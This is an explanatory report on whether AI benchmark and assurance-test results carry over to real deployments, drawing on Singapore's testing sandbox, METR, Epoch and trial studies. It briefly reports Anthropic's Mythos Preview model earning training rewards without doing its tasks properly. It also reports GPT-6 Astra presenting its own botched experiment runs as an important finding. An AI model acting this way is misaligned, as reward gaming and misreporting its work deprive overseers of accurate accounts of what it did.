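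Human review and LLM judges were the most common ways to score the results. Participants thought human review alone couldn't keep up with the volume, but many warned that LLM judges need careful design and comparison with human scores. Participants also recommended checking an application's intermediate steps, such as search results, and considered this essential for agents, though few of the applications were agents. According to the AI Verify Foundation, 15 of the 17 applications summarised text, 13 searched documents before answering, and 12 extracted data from unstructured sources (many did more than one).

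The 17 cases come from deployers who were willing to let an outsider test their product and have someone write about it, so they aren't a random sample of AI applications. Organisations with something to hide probably stayed away. Even among the participants, two remained anonymous and a third appears only as a "High-tech Manufacturer". The AI Verify Foundation says one aim of the pilot was to lay the groundwork for a market in outside testing. The testing firms hope to sell their services in that market. The pilot is good evidence of how such firms test applications, but weak evidence that their tests prevent failures.

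### The Singapore Airlines search assistant

The search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website answers travellers' questions. Like the insurer's assistant, it finds passages in the company's documents and has a language model write the answer. IMDA arranged for the testing firm Resaro to examine it, separately from the pilot's 17 cases. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes each stage.

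The team started with five risks: inaccurate answers, offensive content, bias, leaks of private data, and attacks through prompts. It then considered how likely and how serious each one was, given the safeguards already in place. One safeguard puts the safety rules both before and after the user's question. The team concluded that inaccurate or incomplete answers were the main remaining concern, as the airline had in its own risk process. Resaro therefore concentrated on accuracy and left deliberate attacks out of its test, because it judged that the safeguards already dealt with them. Its account includes no figures on how well the safeguards work against such attacks.

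To build the items, Resaro began with questions that the airline's business units had written for internal tests. It changed their wording, for example with synonyms and spelling mistakes, and used a language model to generate new questions and answers. About two thirds of the final 2,800 questions were entirely synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's.

If all 2,800 questions were independent, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The true margin is probably wider, because some are versions of the same question. More importantly, the set wasn't a random sample of what travellers ask, so even a precise score might not match the assistant's accuracy on the website.

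A language model split each assistant answer and its reference answer into separate claims, and an LLM judge compared the two sets. Suppose the reference answer is "You need a visa, and your passport must be valid for at least six months", which contains two claims. If the assistant says only "You need a visa", its precision is 1, because its one claim is correct. Its recall is 0.5, because it left out one of the two reference claims, and its F1 is 0.67.

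All claims count equally in this method. Leaving out the passport rule could cause a traveller to miss a flight, but it would lower the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. For future tests, Resaro suggests weighting claims by importance, asking each question several times, and measuring how clear the answers are.

Three further measures helped locate faults. Retrieval recall shows whether the search found all the relevant documents, and retrieval precision shows whether it also returned irrelevant ones. Faithfulness shows whether the documents support what the assistant wrote. If no retrieved document supports a false claim in an answer, the model probably made it up. If one does, the fault lies in the search or in the document itself. Measures like these could help a team with a poor overall score work out what to fix.

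Resaro doesn't publish the assistant's scores, and mentions a recall of 0.95 only as an example of how to read the measure. It left the pass mark to the airline, whose choice isn't public. The airline improved the assistant after internal tests, before Resaro began, but Resaro doesn't describe those improvements or mention any that followed its own results. It also doesn't report how often the LLM judge agreed with people. Since Resaro sells this kind of test, its account is more useful as a description of the method than as proof that the method worked.

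### Later cases from the Sandbox

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A deployer chooses a tester through commercial discussions, and the two have three months to complete the tests and write a case study, which the AI Verify Foundation publishes. But IMDA, the foundation and other regulators receive the test results only if the deployer or tester requests it and the recipient agrees, according to the foundation's FAQ. This may partly explain why public summaries contain so few scores.

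By May 2026, the programme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. That total probably includes the pilot, since the latest group had only 13 cases.

One of the 13 was a multilingual customer-service chatbot from the technology company Fourtitude, tested by Dynamo AI. Fourtitude had also taken part in the pilot, with a different tester. The two companies chose four standard risks (invented answers, leaks, undesirable content and attacks through prompts) and added some local ones, which AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* lists as sensitivities about religion, royalty, politics and race. A general benchmark for harmful content would probably have few questions about royalty, although a careless remark about it could do serious damage in some countries.

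The main lesson they reported was that a company can't copy its guardrails (the filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs) from one setting to another. The summary omits the number of test items, the scorer, the failure rate and which filters changed. The lesson is plausible, but Dynamo AI benefits if customers believe it.

The Thai company KBTG and the testing firm Vulcan tested an internal chatbot with questions in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai written with the Roman alphabet. Employees may well write in all four ways, and a test in standard Thai and English would miss the mixed and romanised questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work In The Real World* describes this variety as a challenge for testing but doesn't report how the chatbot's scores differed across the four.

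### A government trial of automated testing

Singapore's government has also tried using AI agents as testers, in a four-month trial with Google that began in August 2025. In one part, an agent checked government websites on which staff had planted faults, such as inactive pages and filler text. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent correctly identified the faults. Planting faults is a good way to check a tester because the people running the trial know what it should find.

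In another part of the trial, agents tested the safety of chatbots in several languages and formats. The agency says the agents were reliable and greatly reduced manual work, but that the method was "not entirely error free". Its summary gives no error rate, so it is unclear whether the agents could replace most manual checks. They could if they missed one unsafe reply in a hundred, but not if they missed one in five.

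### Costs and roles

None of these accounts puts a price on an evaluation. A few mention time or staff, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

| Case | Who tests | Effort reported | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | Thousands of staff hours to build its tests by November 2024 | The model's developer |
| Anthropic | Its own staff and outside partners | About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic |
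| Pilot and Sandbox | An outside firm | Up to three months per application in the Sandbox | The deployer |
| Singapore Airlines | The airline, then Resaro | 2,800 questions | The airline |

Anthropic moved the 150 engineers as part of a wider security effort that began in April, before it knew about the July incidents. Anthropic later concluded that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by outside partners.

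A company like the insurer is likely to spend more on its experts' time than on anything else. If a claims specialist needs three minutes to mark an answer, 200 answers take 10 hours and 2,800 take 140. This explains why Resaro used an LLM judge for its large set, and why the insurer can manage without one for its final test. Specialists also have to write the reference answers and explain what went wrong, and the pilot's participants found that human experts were essential at every stage.

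### Who can stop a release

A government evaluator can warn a developer but can't block its model. When the UK institute was new, techUK (2024), a trade association, noted that it was not a regulator and that developers would still decide what to release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The company under test therefore controls the evaluator's access. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, for good safety reasons, and resumed them with its new rules in place.

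A developer can act on its own results more quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after staff saw signs that the model was earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. But Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

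In Singapore's programme, the deployer decides whether to release an application, and the AI Verify Foundation states that taking part doesn't bring regulatory approval. The foundation reports that 16 of the 17 applications in the pilot were already live, so testing came too late to stop their first release, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group. A bad result could still have led a deployer to withdraw a product or delay a wider launch, but the summaries don't mention any deployer doing so.

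The case reports also include little about what happened after the tests. One exception concerns Standard Chartered, which tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients. In IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, the bank's Mohammed Rahim says the exercise let it compare its approach with others and evaluate the model systematically. The tool was still being piloted that autumn, and the article doesn't report how many of its emails contained errors. If the insurer hires an outside tester, it could include in the contract a second test, three months after launch, on a sample of real conversations, and agree in advance who will withdraw the assistant if it fails.

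## When a result should carry over to another setting: the theory

Few case reports include results from after launch, so an organisation usually has to argue from a test score to its own use. The argument looks like a single step, from "the assistant scored 96% on this test" to "it will do well enough for our customers". Written out, it has at least five premises:

1. The test measures the construct the organisation cares about.
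2. The test items represent the inputs the system will receive.
3. The tested configuration is the deployed one.
4. Users and workflow don't alter the result.
5. The score relates to the outcome that matters.

This way of arguing comes from educational testing, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adapt it in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge because one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold. On this view, validity is a property of a particular inference from a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another.

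The first premise concerns construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the quality in question. The next three concern external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as whether a finding holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The fifth also depends on what the organisation values.

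### How each premise can fail

BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, and developers often report a model's accuracy on it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it behaves like a measure of bias by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly (convergent validity) and agree less with benchmarks that measure other things (discriminant validity). Rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model may therefore score well on BBQ because it reasons well, even if the items, configuration and users all match the intended use.

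This doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias, because benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly with one another, and there is no settled measure to compare them with. But BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so buyers have little other evidence about bias. More broadly, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

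The second premise can fail even when a test measures the right skill. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested the third premise separately in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Most benchmark scores come from an application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to a model, while most people use a chat website. The researchers sent the same prompts both ways to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems and marked the answers the same way. Across nine benchmarks, API scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher. For GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the gap was 19 points.

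Adding publicly circulated copies of the websites' standing instructions to the API requests barely changed the accuracy gap. Providers don't reveal exactly which model version a website uses, so part of the gap may come from different models. Either way, the API score doesn't measure the website's accuracy. An insurer that builds its own assistant on the API avoids this gap, but its prompts, search component and filters can create another.

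Users can make the fourth premise false. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a study of 1,298 people. Models working alone did well on medical scenarios, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group. Some users left out information, and some didn't follow good advice. Similarly, an insurer's customer might ask about a burst pipe without mentioning that the house has been empty for six weeks.

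For the fifth premise, Mukundan and colleagues cite a trial in which access to GPT-4 improved school students' results in maths practice but left them doing worse than a control group once it was taken away. The practice scores were accurate but didn't measure learning, which was the outcome that mattered. A good average can also hide what Kirgis and colleagues call a deployment bottleneck, a specific failure that severely limits a system's usefulness. If an assistant answers every question correctly but can't register a claim for a jointly owned house, joint owners still have to phone.

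Even a correct forecast of the outcome isn't enough to decide whether to release the assistant. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a decision rule should reflect the costs and benefits, be fair to different groups, and avoid harmful side effects. An insurer might close its phone line because the assistant scored well, which would hurt customers who find typing difficult.

### Reweighting a score

If the second premise fails only because the test has the wrong mix of items, arithmetic can repair it. Suppose a system has been tested on 1,000 questions in three groups:

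| Group | Accuracy | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 20% |
| Medium | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The overall score is the accuracy in each group multiplied by that group's share, added up:

benchmark: 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

deployment: 0.2 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 68%

The system is the same in both lines, and the 18-point drop comes entirely from the different mix of groups. Readers need the score for each group to calculate the drop, so they can't make the correction if the publisher releases only the 86%.

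Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each group is the same in deployment as in the test. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs alone "covariate shift". *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for correcting covariate shift by reweighting: the relation between inputs and correct labels must stay the same, and the test must cover every kind of case that occurs in the target setting. The organisation must also be able to sort questions into groups without looking at whether the system got them right, because the calculation is circular if "hard" just means "the system failed".

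A small local sample can check the main assumption. Suppose staff mark the answers to 50 real questions from each group and find 47 correct for easy questions, 41 for medium and 15 for hard. The first two rates, 94% and 82%, are close to the benchmark's. The third is 30% instead of 50%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation and the real hard questions are harder than the benchmark's. Using the local rates lowers the estimate for deployment from 68% to 58%. A sample this small would probably miss a drop of five or ten points, so finding no clear difference would rule out only large changes.

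The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the 86% has a margin of error of about 2 points and the reweighted 68% has one of about 5, because half of the new estimate depends on only 100 hard questions. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a compromise using milder weights, which reduce the random error but correct less of the mismatch.

If 10% of real questions involve two policies and the benchmark has none, reweighting doesn't help, because accuracy on those questions could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If accuracy on the other 90% averages 68%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 71%. Local testing is the only way to narrow that range without further assumptions.

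### Why two sound studies may not combine

Organisations often try to fill gaps in the argument by combining results from several studies. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why this can fail even if every study is sound. Reynolds borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether there is good reason to extend a result from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. This is hard to judge because the same results fit several generalisations. A model that passes a legal test may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering legal questions when someone supplies the text.

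Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for the law itself. Both results can be correct without the application's memos being reliable after review. If its search misses a controlling case (a precedent that decides the question) on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft shows that the case is missing, a fifth of the final memos will be defective. Neither study measured this failure, because the model test involved no search and the review study counted only invented citations.

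Reynolds proposes checking whether the end of one study matches the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Several of these differ here, although both studies are about "legal work".

Combining two studies can give a wrong prediction even when they match in all five respects. Reynolds describes reviewers who catch some kinds of error more easily than others. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the effect, assuming that reviewers catch every invented citation and miss every omitted case.

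| Per 100 drafts | System A (higher benchmark score) | System B (lower score) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that omit a case | 8 | 2 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 2 | 38 |
| All defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects left after review, as predicted from the average catch rate | 2 | 8 |
| Defects actually left after review | 8 | 2 |

Reviewers catch 40 of the 50 defects, or 80%. Applying that average to each system predicts that A's final memos will be better, when in fact B's are. In general, the chance of a final defect at a given benchmark score is

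P(final defect | score) = Σ P(final defect | draft, score) × P(draft | score),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of draft, here defective or sound. The review study supplies only P(final defect | draft). Using it in the formula is safe if, once the state of the draft is known, the system's score provides no further information about what reviewers will miss. In this example it does, because the higher-scoring system makes errors that are harder to see.

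The legal figures in Reynolds's example are also constructed, but Reynolds cites real vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched a trusted database. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of the tools. Reynolds accepts that existing validity theory can already accommodate these points. Reynolds's contribution is a procedure for finding the gaps, and a trial is still needed to show whether organisations that use it make better decisions.

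### When nobody can say what the inputs will be

Premise 2 assumes that there is a definite population of inputs to represent. Mukundan and colleagues argue that there may be no justified way to specify one for open-ended conversation. A benchmark average estimates performance over some distribution of inputs, meaning the possible inputs and how often each occurs. Anyone who treats that average as a guarantee for a particular use needs reasons to expect future inputs to follow the same distribution. But what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the workflow. Anyone can write down a distribution over all possible conversations, but that doesn't provide evidence that real conversations will follow it.

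Changing the system can even change the inputs. If the insurer's old assistant replied "That depends on how long the house was empty", many customers would then type a number of days. If a new version explains the 30-day rule at once, they might ask about repairs instead. Records of conversations with the old version are then a poor guide to what customers will type to the new one.

The argument is convincing against guarantees but weaker against estimates. During its pilot, the insurer can treat each whole conversation as one item, mark a random sample, and check whether the success rate is stable from week to week. It still has to assume that next month will resemble this one. A big storm could prove that wrong, but the assumption is an ordinary one that the insurer can keep checking. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow, such as one with fixed tasks and inputs, may permit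 a defensible distribution. Elsewhere they recommend testing a range of scenarios and making narrower claims. Before launch, the insurer could say that its assistant handled 28 of 30 kinds of conversation correctly, without presenting that as a forecast for all customers.

### Do rankings transfer better than scores?

A buyer may only need to know which system is better, and rankings sometimes carry over to a new setting even when scores don't. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Researchers built a new test set for it using the original method, and according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, accuracy fell by about 11% to 14% while the rankings held. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows that none of the original top 13 models moved by more than one place on one version of the new set.

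More recent results are mixed. *SHELF* (2026) compared 24 models that help to sort library records by subject. Rankings on artificial records agreed well with rankings on two real collections, across four forms of the task. But when *HARENA* (2026) compared programs that recognise human activities from sensor data, the typical rank correlation between two individual datasets was only 0.21 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). For language models, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that rankings on two sets of maths problems became much more consistent after each model had adapted to the task, so the original rankings probably reflected, in part, familiarity with a type of question.

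Rankings are least reliable when systems have similar scores. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs and chat websites, the rank correlation was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores were between about 92% and 96%. With only seven systems, each correlation is imprecise, but the pattern makes sense because a small change can reorder close scores.

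A change in the mix of inputs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second system scores 90% on easy questions, 80% on medium and 65% on hard. It scores lower than the system in the reweighting example on the benchmark (84.5% against 86%) but higher in deployment (74.5% against 68%). If one system were at least as good as the other in every group, its average would be at least as high under any mix of those groups. Comparing systems group by group is therefore safer than comparing their averages.

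Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that in a planning test with 20 teams, public and private rankings correlated, but private scores averaged 11.3 points lower. An insurer that requires a score of 95% could therefore use the public results to choose the best system and still release it before it meets that requirement.

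### Can partial evidence improve a choice?

An imperfect benchmark can still be useful for deciding what to test next. Suppose the insurer can test only three of ten candidate models. If it picks three at random, it has a 30% chance of including the best one. Using a benchmark that tends to favour models that do better in the insurer's application would improve those odds, and the insurer would still catch a bad choice in its local test.

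The benefit depends on the relation being positive. Reynolds cites a study in which researchers ranked language models with psychological tests designed for people. For sexism and racism, this ranking was the reverse of the ranking based on the models' behaviour in related tasks. Anyone who used those tests to choose a model would have done worse than by picking at random.

Partial evidence also supports some decisions better than others. An assistant that fails many well-worded questions is unlikely to do better on vague ones, so the insurer can reasonably hold it back. Passing the well-worded questions is weaker grounds for release, because the assistant may still fail on vague ones.

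### What a local test can supply

The most direct way to supply a missing premise is to test locally. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a law firm tests a drafting tool on two kinds of past request, 200 of each, and will accept at most 3% defective memos after review. For questions about termination clauses, 38 drafts have defects, and one still does after lawyers review them. The upper confidence limit on the defect rate after review is 2.35%, so the firm can use the tool for these questions. For questions about reasonable notice, 52 drafts have defects, and 18 still do after review. The lower confidence limit is 5.9%, so the firm can't use the tool for those questions.

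When the firm also adds irrelevant cases to the search results for termination clauses, two memos have defects after review. The upper limit is 3.11%, and Reynolds counts that claim as unresolved. Averaging the results would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of request.

Reynolds says that such a test replaces the benchmark. The firm has direct evidence about its own memos, but it tested only one system, so it hasn't shown that a higher benchmark score goes with fewer defects. To show that, it would have to run several systems on the same requests.

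A local test covers real inputs, the deployed configuration and, if real staff or customers take part, the workflow, but it can still measure the wrong construct or outcome. If the law firm had counted only invented citations, its local test would have missed omitted cases, just as the earlier study did. The result also applies only to the versions and kinds of request that the firm tested. For organisations with less money, Reynolds suggests a modest audit of old cases and running the tool alongside normal work without affecting it, followed by a more limited release.

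### Differences to look for

For each difference below, an organisation can look for evidence that it doesn't matter, test it locally, or make a narrower claim.

- **Construct:** Does the test score the quality that matters, by a definition the organisation accepts? Reading 20 items with their marks is a quick check.
- **Mix of inputs:** Do topics, difficulty, language and wording occur in the same proportions? If not, reweight the score and check a local sample from each group.
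- **Missing cases:** Which real requests have no counterpart in the test?
- **System:** Are the model version, prompt, search component, tools, filters and means of access the same?
- **Limits:** Will the system have the same time, budget and number of attempts?
- **Conversation:** Did the test use single questions, although real users will reply to what the system says?
- **Users:** What will real users leave out, misunderstand or ignore?
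- **Review:** Will someone check the output, and can that person see the kinds of error this system makes?
- **Outcome:** Does the test count the same thing as the decision depends on, such as defects in final memos instead of drafts?
- **Groups and serious failures:** Could a good average hide poor results for some users, or a rare error that no number of good answers can offset?
- **Period:** What has changed since the test, and which future changes will require a new one?

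## Studies that compare test results with outcomes in use

The differences listed above are reasons a score might not carry over to a particular use. Checking whether it does requires comparing the test result with measurements of what happens in use. The easiest of these studies compare one ranking with another and don't involve real users. Trials and records of working systems give more direct evidence, but they take months or years, so many of their results describe models that newer ones have replaced.

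### Correlations between rankings

In educational testing, predictive validity is the extent to which a test score predicts a later outcome, such as how well applicants with high entrance marks do at university. If the insurer had released five versions of its assistant, it could rank them by test score and again by the share of real customers who got a correct answer. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

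1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a version's two ranks and n is the number of versions. Suppose the versions that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the test come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th in use. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. That looks high, but two unrelated orders of five would agree at least this well about 7% of the time.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper from June 2026, argues that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity instead of average score. It uses the term narrowly, to mean the correlation between rankings on one set of test items and rankings on another. Its main evidence comes from a 149-team competition on industrial maintenance tasks, in which the organisers compared public scores with scores on hidden tasks. The correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning part and −0.13 among 13 teams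 in the execution part. The interval for the execution part was about −0.64 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with either a negative or a moderate positive correlation.

The paper also cites Exgentic, a study of general-purpose agents on six benchmarks, where the correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.85 means that the better of two agents on one benchmark is also better on the other about 83% of the time. At 0.32, this falls to about 61%, not much above the 50% expected by chance.

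Other examples in the paper suggest why rankings and scores change. In a benchmark on predicting machine failures, agents passed 80.6% of tasks when the requests were precise, but only 48.6% when they were worded vaguely, as machine operators' requests tend to be. The pass rate also differed between bearings (84.1%) and motors (42.7%), although the tasks had the same format.

The paper acknowledges that it has no data linking rankings to outcomes in use, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms the agent raises. All its own examples come from industrial maintenance, and many come from unpublished reports. It does state conditions that would refute its position, including a finding that rankings are stable, with correlations of 0.85 or more in most comparisons.

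A study of live systems would also cover only those that did well enough in testing to be released. Test scores usually correlate less strongly with outcomes among a few similar high scorers than among all the candidates, so a weak correlation among released products doesn't prove that the test was useless for choosing them.

### Experts review work that passed

SWE-bench Verified counts an agent's software fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In real projects, maintainers also decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for the benchmark. The maintainers were not told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

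The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's fixes for 34% of the issues it attempted, its adjusted score is 50%.

After the adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

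METR calculated its intervals as if the 68% were exact, so they understate the uncertainty in the adjustment. The 68% is based on 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the true figure were 55%, the average gap would shrink to about 18 points, which is still large.

Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions, and GPT-5 did worse on these points than the Anthropic models. A company that wants a quick internal script might not care about the conventions, so the maintainers' verdict would be too strict for it.

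The review was also stricter than real work would be, because each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems. The review was more lenient in another way, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current coding agents. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these mostly disappear when the analysis includes only models that led the benchmark at release.

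### Grading models on an employer's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work that its own staff do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the models to the same standards as Epoch's employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

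Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the models may have met the easier requirements, so a person could have more than a third of the work left. Epoch would have rejected the models' work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

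Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The index and the work results also differed in October, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on the work.

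With only 11 tasks, chance could explain a small difference between two models. If the gap between them varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Chance could then explain a 5-point lead but would be unlikely to explain a 17-point lead. The results also reflect one employer's standards, and a company with different work might rank the models differently.

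Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has dropped it from the evaluation. The published averages therefore leave out a task that AI does well.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Epoch researchers Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of professional work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job.

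### What a randomised trial can establish

Expert graders judge an AI system's output, but the outcome often depends on what people do with that output. A randomised trial can measure this by assigning people at random to work with or without the system. Because people don't choose their own group, any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of access to the system.

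The May 2026 *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include a template for stating such a result, which covers the people and the task, the AI access they had, the effect with its interval, what the comparison group had, and the period. The insurer might conclude: "Among 2,000 home insurance customers, access to the assistant raised the share who understood their cover by 6 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 10), compared with our existing web page, over eight weeks." A claim about anything else, such as car insurance or next year's model, needs more evidence.

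Studies that use random assignment can still give misleading results. Customers in the comparison group might ask another chatbot on their phones, which would make the insurer's assistant look less useful than it is. The provider might also update the model during the study. The guidelines recommend monitoring which tools people use, fixing the model version, and assigning whole teams to the same group if colleagues are likely to share answers.

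The guidelines also set the threshold for claiming a new effect at a p-value of 0.005, rather than the conventional 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect. The insurer's example would narrowly meet the stricter threshold, with a p-value of about 0.003. One reason for caution is that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones.

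Running a trial doesn't make up for measuring the wrong outcome. If the insurer measured how quickly customers closed the chat, it could prove that the assistant made them leave sooner without learning whether they understood their policy. The guidelines draw on established practice in medicine and other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether AI trials that follow them are better.

### The public and medical chatbots

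*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford-led trial mentioned earlier, measured the same models alone and with users. It gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

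| Group | Model named a relevant condition when given the full description | Model named one in conversation with a participant | Relevant conditions each participant listed, on average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition. The control group's odds of identifying one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

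Participants often left out symptoms, so the models had less information than in the test. Of 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added symptoms later. Participants also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than the models at separating good suggestions from bad.

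The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They chose 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than participants using the same models had scored in the study, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. When a language model played the patient instead, the results were also better than those of real people, and varied less. Simulated customers are an obvious way for the insurer to test its chatbot before launch, but they could likewise overstate how well it will work with real customers.

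The participants weren't ill, and they had read a description instead of noticing symptoms themselves. The trial covered only ten situations. All three models have since been superseded, and a newer one that asks better questions might get more information out of people, but the trial can't show whether that would be enough.

People with medical training can benefit much more from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to work through cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of those without it did. The students' training may have helped them describe the case and judge the reply.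 However, Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone, so training can't be the whole explanation.

### Do coding agents save developers time?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so anyone relying on that benchmark would have expected AI to save time, and the developers believed that it had.

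One developer who took part in the METR study accepts its finding for the models and tasks in the trial, but warns in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* against applying it more widely. Developers at the time mostly used models like Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and the trial covered only a selected kind of task.

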